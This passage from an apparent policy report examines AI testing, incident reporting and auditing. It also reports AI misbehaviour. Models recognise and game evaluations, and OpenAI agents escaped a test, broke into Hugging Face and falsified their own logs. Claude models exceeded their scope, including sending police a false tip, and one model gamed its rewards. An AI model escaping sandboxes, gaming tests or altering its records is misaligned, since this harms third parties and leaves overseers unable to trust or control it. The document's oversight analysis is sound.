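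Testers can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to turn up, as the auditor did when she added career gaps to 200 CVs. This can expose a fault quickly, but it doesn't show how often the fault will occur in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that rate. A language model's answer to the same query can vary at random, so researchers can calculate how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even when it produced a good one. Jones and colleagues used the highest of these probabilities to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries, and the forecasts were reasonably accurate. The method still needs test queries that resemble the real ones.

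### A setting unlike real use

The best-known example of a mismatch is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three US health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it, and the FDA had not reviewed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

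*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

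Differences between the patients explain only part of the gap. Michigan's researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, and the figure of 0.63 comes from scoring the model once per hospital stay. When the researchers scored it on predicting sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. So the developer's test partly measured something other than what the hospital cared about. The study covers one hospital and an old version of the model. Epic has since overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

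Two studies of recalls cover many more products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar group and added reports of problems from the United States and 18 European countries.

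| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Outcome measured | Any recall by November 2024 | Time to recall, up to August 2024 |
| Timing | 43.4% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Half of recalled devices had their recall within 15 months |
| Main result on evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high when information on clinical studies was missing (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

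Lee and colleagues conclude that the FDA's 510(k) clearance procedure may overlook early failures of AI medical devices. The share of recalls that came in the first year after clearance was about twice as large for these devices as for 510(k) devices in general. But that share counts recall events, and one device could have many. Manufacturers recalled only 3.4% of the AI devices within a year of clearance.

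The later study gives weaker support for the link between evidence and recalls. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. The differences shrank after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where information was missing, with widely overlapping margins of error. Ren and colleagues report missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that it raised the risk.

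Their adjustment may also hide part of the effect, because it included problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to a recall, then comparing only devices with similar problems leaves out some of the harm that poor testing did.

A clinical study of a device can also give little evidence of how the device will work in use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Details of the study's design were available for only four of those 13 devices, information by age group for two, and information by sex for one.

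Recalls don't measure how often a device is wrong, because they happen only when somebody notices a fault after authorisation and the manufacturer acts on it. A bad device that nobody checks may never be recalled. The fault may also lie outside the AI. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of those that were software alone. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch early might explain this, but listed companies may also sell more devices and hear more complaints. The 2025 study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, although an update is the obvious way to repair software.

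Above all, neither study compared a device's test results with its later performance. The studies suggest that devices with published evidence fare better, perhaps because careful companies both run studies and build better products. One finding does suggest that the setting in which a device is used matters. The problem reported most often for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, was people using them in ways the manufacturer had not expected. A trial in which trained staff follow the manual would probably miss this problem.

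### Recognising the test

Volkswagen deliberately tuned its diesel cars to pass a test, but a language model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions are often tidier or stranger than what real users write.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have become much more capable since, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks. That figure excludes any cases where the model recognised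 the test without mentioning it.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding its mistakes. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and experiments that changed its written reasoning showed that it acted covertly less often when it thought it was in a test. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in use.

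By 2026, signs that models recognized tests were limiting what outside evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, says that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model referred to being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. In a clean run of 10,000 tests, only 1,000 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the run rules out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000, ten times the limit calculated earlier. The developer doesn't know which 1,000 they were. If the model recognises every test, running more of them won't show how often it fails in use.

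A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it would be in use. In the summer's cybersecurity incidents, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. The models also ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. There is no reason to expect the same rate when customers use a model with its safeguards on for tasks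 such as editing a spreadsheet.

Experience with earlier models offers some evidence unavailable from tests. In a risk report, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 4.6's similarity to its predecessors as evidence that the model isn't being deceptive in ways that would undermine evaluations. This inference is reasonable while each model resembles the last, but it gets weaker when a developer changes its training methods or the model's abilities increase sharply.

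### Harm that comes before release

A test that accurately predicts how a model will behave in use cannot prevent harm that happens during the test itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

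In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police had marked it as spam and, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them in October.

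Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so this failure happened while testing a released model. A fourth cybersecurity incident, which Anthropic traced to January 2026, is a clearer case of harm before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system before the model went on sale. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. An authority that examined only finished models would have examined them too late in both cases, and it would never see the internal models that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

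Defenders of prevention can reply that checks don't have to happen at public release. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused some evaluations and asked outside testers to take new precautions. Before a cybersecurity test, testers should cut off internet access by default, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution, since models look for ways around impossible tasks. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. The company had also intervened in training. In February it undid three days of work on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These measures are all preventive, but so far the company has been checking itself.

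Developers can also release a model in stages. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both give some models to selected partners first. Suppose the medical chatbot passed its 10,000 tests but gives dangerous advice in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. If the developer opens it to 1% of users, they will have about 10,000 conversations on the first day, with a 95% chance of at least one dangerous answer. If somebody is checking the answers, the developer could learn of the fault after about three dangerous ones, instead of the 300 expected on the first day of a full release.

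Medical regulators could do something similar. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Hospitals can also run a silent trial, in which the software makes predictions that no doctor sees. Michigan's hospital treated about 240 sepsis cases a month, so a one-month silent trial would have been enough to show that the model missed most of them, without affecting any patient.

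Staged release has limits. Selected partners may be more skilled and better behaved than the public, and the first users bear a risk they may not know about. A stage lasting a week will miss harms that take months to appear, such as dependence on a companion chatbot. Even one failure can be too many if it can't be undone, so laboratory tests remain necessary for the worst risks. A trial with real users is already a form of performance assessment. The remaining disagreement is about who decides whether the system moves to the next stage, and whether the developer has to prove that it should.

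### Predictions on the record

Developers could settle much of this by writing down before release how often they expect each kind of incident, then comparing that prediction with what happens. For the medical chatbot, the prediction might be 20 to 60 dangerous answers per million conversations in the first three months. The developer would define a dangerous answer in advance and give the prediction to a regulator or auditor, so that nobody could revise it later. Doctors would then review a random sample of real conversations, because complaints alone would miss most errors. At the predicted rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about two to six dangerous answers, so checking for rare failures would be expensive, though software could help the doctors find the conversations worth reading.

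One correct prediction could be luck. If 50 developers each gave a range they were 90% sure of, about 45 of the ranges should contain the observed rate. If only 15 did, and most of the misses were too optimistic, regulators would have good reason to move money from approval to monitoring. Tests might predict well in some fields, such as X-ray software, and badly in others, such as agents.

The misses would also help show which problem caused them. If failures occurred in conversations much like the tests, the developer had probably run too few tests. If they clustered among users or tasks missing from the tests, the test setting was wrong. To check whether the model had recognised the tests, the developer could remove personal details from the real conversations that went badly and replay them with and without signs that they were tests. If the model did better with the signs, recognising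 a test had probably changed its behaviour.

If regulators keep systems that fail their tests off the market, nobody learns whether those systems would have caused harm, just as a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Regulators could still compare the incident rates of systems that barely passed and systems that passed easily. If the rates were the same, the test scores would be a poor reason for refusing a licence.

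## Are failures found, and who finds them?

Nobody can check a developer's prediction of how often its system will fail without finding the failures. Liability has the same weakness. In Shavell's model, *q* is the probability that a company has to pay after causing harm. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the system and win the case. If each step succeeds four times in five, then

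*q = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51*

The solvent firm in the earlier example tests its product only if *q* is above 0.5. Here *q* is just above that, so the firm would test. If only half of the victims notice the harm, *q* falls to 0.32 and the firm skips testing. A regulator also can't issue a fine or an order until someone notices the harm and traces it. Monitoring is supposed to make both steps more likely, but it covers only the failures that the company thought to measure, and outsiders learn of those failures only if the company tells someone.

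### What incident databases contain

Most research on AI failures relies on public collections of reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The database groups news articles and other published reports by incident, so it contains only failures that somebody has found and made public.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the largest attempt to use the incident database to test accountability rules. The researchers started with 1,365 records. They kept incidents from 2020 onwards that bore on the governance of systems in use, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480. Software then searched the reports and the database's labels for signs that companies had followed nine provisions of the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk management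 framework from NIST. For example, words about recalls or shutdowns counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators found 456 of the 480 incidents in the study, or 95%. In 77.1% of incidents, the study's software found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires.

| | Found internally (24 incidents) | Found by outsiders (456 incidents) |
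|---|---|---|
| At least partly compliant with the AI Act | 21 (87.5%) | 24 (5.3%) |
| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 23 (95.8%) | 265 (58.1%) |

Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective step a company can take. They warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways too, and that 24 cases is a small number. A more basic flaw is that the software assessed compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that a company's own monitoring detected already counted as evidence of monitoring. Part of the large gap between the two groups therefore came from the method of assessment. A statistical test showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot rule out this explanation. The smaller gap under the NIST framework may be more informative, since only one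 of the five NIST provisions concerns monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues could check this by leaving out the detection method and recalculating the results.

The 77.1% figure measures at most how often public reports lacked signs of a practice that the law will require of some companies. It doesn't show that companies broke the law, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply when the study came out in May. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe or involved systems that the Act would not treat as high-risk.

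News reports are also poor evidence of whether developers monitor their systems, because a journalist writing about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice has little reason to mention the developer's monitoring plan. The study treated missing information inconsistently. When reports did not mention monitoring, it usually classed the incident as non-compliant with the AI Act, but when they did not mention data protection safeguards, it usually recorded "insufficient evidence", which was the result for 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied. The apparent difference between the two laws may therefore come from how the study classified incidents. The study also found no sign of an official incident report in 82.9% of the cases where it looked for one, but such reports are often confidential.

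The study also reports that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment. That percentage matches 478 of all 480 incidents, but no whole number of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR would produce it. The study therefore seems to count companies as lacking an assessment even where the law did not require one.

Even the 95% figure is weak evidence of how many failures companies find themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which companies find 800 and outsiders find 200. The companies fix most of theirs quietly, and only 8 become public. News outlets report 152 of the outsiders' discoveries. The database would then contain 160 incidents, 95% of them found by outsiders, although companies had found 80% of all the failures. The database would look the same if another 5,000 failures had gone unnoticed.

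The 95% figure does show that when the public hears about a failure, it is rarely because the company found it. Publicity seems to have some effect. In 57.5% of the incidents, the software found signs that a company had recalled, suspended or removed a system, often after outside pressure. The true share may be lower, because a keyword search can count a demand for a recall as an actual recall.

### Crashes that companies must report

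In road safety, by comparison, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes since June 2021. The rule covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company has to report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

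The company does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash, so doubt about the cause is no excuse for not reporting it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an incident counts only if the system led to the harm, and an employer may not know whether it did.

Compulsory reports still do not show which system is safest. In June 2022, NHTSA published about ten months of reports on driver-assistance systems, covering 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 Hondas. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank manufacturers, because they did not account for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far people drove them. Companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. Teslas send data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers depend more on customers to tell them.

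An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 200 | 20 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of crashes the maker learns about | 100% | 50% |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Maker A could report ten times as many crashes as Maker B even though B's system crashes four times as often per mile. A regulator would need both makers' mileage to see that B's reported crash rate is twice A's, and an estimate of how many crashes each maker fails to report to see that B's true rate is four times A's. Even then, the comparison would be unfair if one system drove mainly on motorways and the other in cities.

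Comparing driverless taxi companies' crash records with police figures for human drivers would make human drivers look safer than they are, because the police figures are less complete. The companies own their cars, record every trip and know their mileage, so they should miss few crashes. But NHTSA estimates that more than half of crashes that damage only property, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to police.

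Companies may also report late or leave things out. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. NHTSA could find such problems because a crash leaves damaged cars, witnesses and sometimes a police file to compare with the company's account.

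A wrongly rejected job application leaves none of these. A reporting duty for the CV software could still use a trigger that requires no interpretation, such as any month in which the shortlisting rates of two groups differ by more than a set amount. The firm would have to report the difference before anyone had established that it was unlawful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI missed several chances to notice the best-documented AI incident of 2026. In July, agents that it was testing for their hacking abilities escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Staff had already seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led them to the agents' improvised message board, but that the people on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

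On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. So people at the company had noticed the problem twice, but what they knew had not reached the leaders deciding whether to continue.

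Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that software using a language model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion. The company stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose model they ran on.

OpenAI says a security alert flagged unusual activity in its systems on 19 July. It connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Tracing the attack to its source took information from both companies, because Hugging Face had evidence of the harm and OpenAI had the agents' records. Mumtaz and colleagues' categories would fit this case badly, because an outsider found the attack and the developer found its source.

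The two sides in the later lawsuit give different accounts of how the attack was discovered. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the companies made contact. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, and the companies' messages from those days could show which account is correct. A court can order OpenAI to produce them.

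Hugging Face could detect the attack more easily than most organisations could, because it is an AI company with its own security staff and automated defences. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. A small charity or a local hospital might not have been able to do that, or might not have noticed the intruders at all.

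### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company between late July and mid-August examining part of what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions and run more experiments, and once to receive more complete data after they had pointed out gaps.

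The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could trick the scoring software. They had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some details, always on a small scale. Auditors usually treat such records as evidence of what a system did, so an auditor of an AI agent needs copies that the agent cannot alter.

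METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how the company had investigated and planned to fix the problem. The report therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than it explains why people failed to stop them.

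OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. METR also says that while editing, the investigators kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but that they stand by their conclusions. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are better treated as estimates than as exact counts.

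METR has since asked for more access in future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. That search would show whether the July attack was rare or an unusually visible case of a common kind of incident.

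### OpenAI's response and California's suit

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during training and testing. When a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule addresses the staff's decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue after they saw an alert.

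OpenAI was already using such monitoring on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after studying the attack and improving its monitoring, so the system may do less well on a new attack.

The investigation of one incident uncovered others. By late July, OpenAI had found that agents had also used other people's accounts on several outside services. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Some of these failures had gone unnoticed or undisclosed for months, so the number of known incidents depended partly on how hard the companies looked.

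No federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by IAPS, a policy institute. State officials wanted to know how many more incidents there were. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a coalition of 15 states sought answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in August and announced another subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

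California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges in its complaint that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. It also alleges that the company sent mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages in reply to subpoenas. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

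Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court order against the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, but it could be far larger if the court counted each person the company misled. The order could matter more than either sum, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

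OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A count of 80 is not enough to show whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this set of experiments alone. Without the total number of runs and a shared definition of losing control, nobody can calculate a rate or compare it with another company's. A developer that looks harder for such incidents will also find more of them.

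### Estimating what nobody reports

A reporting law could fix part of this by requiring developers to submit usage figures along with incidents. For agents, that might mean the number of runs and how long they lasted, broken down by type of task and the agents' permissions. For the CV software, it would mean the number of applications ranked. Regulators could then compare rates and see whether a fall in incidents came from safer systems or from less use.

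To estimate what companies miss or conceal, inspectors would also have to examine a random sample of ordinary use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 agent runs in a quarter and reports 40 incidents. Inspectors read the records of 5,000 runs chosen at random and find 6 incidents, 2 of which the developer had reported. They read a twentieth of the runs, so they would estimate 120 incidents in all, about a third of them reported.

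That estimate is rough because the sample contains only 6 incidents. The true total could plausibly be from about 44 to 260, and at the lower end the developer would have reported nearly every incident. If the inspectors read 20,000 runs and found 24 incidents, the range would narrow to about 77 to 179. Software could do the first reading if people checked a sample of the runs it marked as harmless. The inspectors would also have to choose the runs themselves, from records that neither the developer nor its agents could change.

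Inspections would also reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly. Without them, a company that monitors carefully and reports every incident looks worse than one that does little monitoring. If inspectors published the estimated share of incidents that each company had reported, the careful company would get credit for its thorough reporting. Regulators could also fine companies for hiding incidents and impose no penalty for reporting minor ones.

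The same inspections would test monitoring more fairly than the 87.5% and 5.3% figures in Mumtaz and colleagues' study. Inspectors could look for failures in the same way at companies with strong and weak monitoring, then check how many of those failures each company already knew about. If strong monitoring made little difference, regulators would have reason to spend more on outside inspection. If companies with strong monitoring had found most of their failures but told nobody, the law would need to concentrate on disclosure. If neither the companies nor the people affected had noticed most of the failures, liability would be weak even with generous rules of evidence.

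## Do auditors find problems, and do audits change conduct?

A company may miss a failure, or notice it and keep quiet. Supporters of audit expect an outsider to expose the failure and the company to then fix it, but either step can fail.

Much of the research on detection consists of experiments in which someone hides a flaw in an AI model and others look for it. The evidence on whether audits change conduct comes from repeat tests of face analysis software, a New York City law on hiring tools and a trial with factories in India.

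### Looking for planted flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams of researchers to discover it. The aim was to get high scores from the *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The experimenters wrote fictional documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases. It also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents. The experimenters then trained it to conceal its aim.

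Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer could, and did not discover it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried inputs designed to trick the model into revealing the aim, and used software that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

With only four teams, skill or luck may explain some of the difference. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, which gave the successful teams a clue that auditors of ordinary products would lack. For example, nobody at the CV firm wrote a document saying that the software should mark down people with career gaps.

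AI agents can now do some of this searching. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an agent the same problem. The agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would have a 75% chance of including at least one right answer, but an auditor would have no easy way to tell which of the ten reports, if any, were right.

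*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The auditing agent did best with tools that only question the model, so access to the weights may matter less than the four-team experiment suggested. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so detection rates from such tests don't measure the auditor's skill alone. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

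Software engineers have long used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If an auditor finds 8 of 10 planted faults, she has caught 80% of them. If she also finds 12 real faults and catches those at the same rate, there are 15 in all and she has missed 3. But if she is only half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, she has caught 40% of the real faults, so there are 30 and she has missed 18. She cannot tell which estimate is right, because nobody has a complete list of the real faults.

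People who take part in an exercise with planted flaws also expect to find something, whereas an auditor of an ordinary product has to decide whether an odd result is a fault at all. Experiments could test the effect of this expectation by including models without planted flaws and counting the false alarms. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even for known risks, tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build. Planted flaws are most useful for ruling auditors out, since someone who misses simple ones is unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

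### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what an auditor can find when no one has planted a problem. In August, Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

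METR also read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

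METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR found that the public wording sounded more certain than the private analysis, which someone who read only the public report could not have known. It did not find a clear error, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

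Alongside this review, METR measured the acceleration itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

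METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

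| What METR concluded | What readers can check | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The trend in a combined benchmark score: 1.9 times as fast, or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions | Other important measures, including estimates of progress in algorithms |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up | Little beyond METR's judgement and some remarks from staff | The main reasons for crediting AI |
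| Nothing METR saw would clearly stop further acceleration | The conclusion | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts |

The third conclusion follows the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The published benchmark evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, perhaps because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR judges that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two, but readers must take that judgement on trust because they cannot test it.

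Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could increase the risk that the assessment was supposed to measure. But withholding them also serves the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report from Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary.

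Anthropic also controlled part of the scope, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no bad result to hide, but the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided.

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes. Redactions were heavy when METR had much deeper access and was studying trade secrets. In October, Anthropic's *An update on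 independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the employee-like access the company had promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions.

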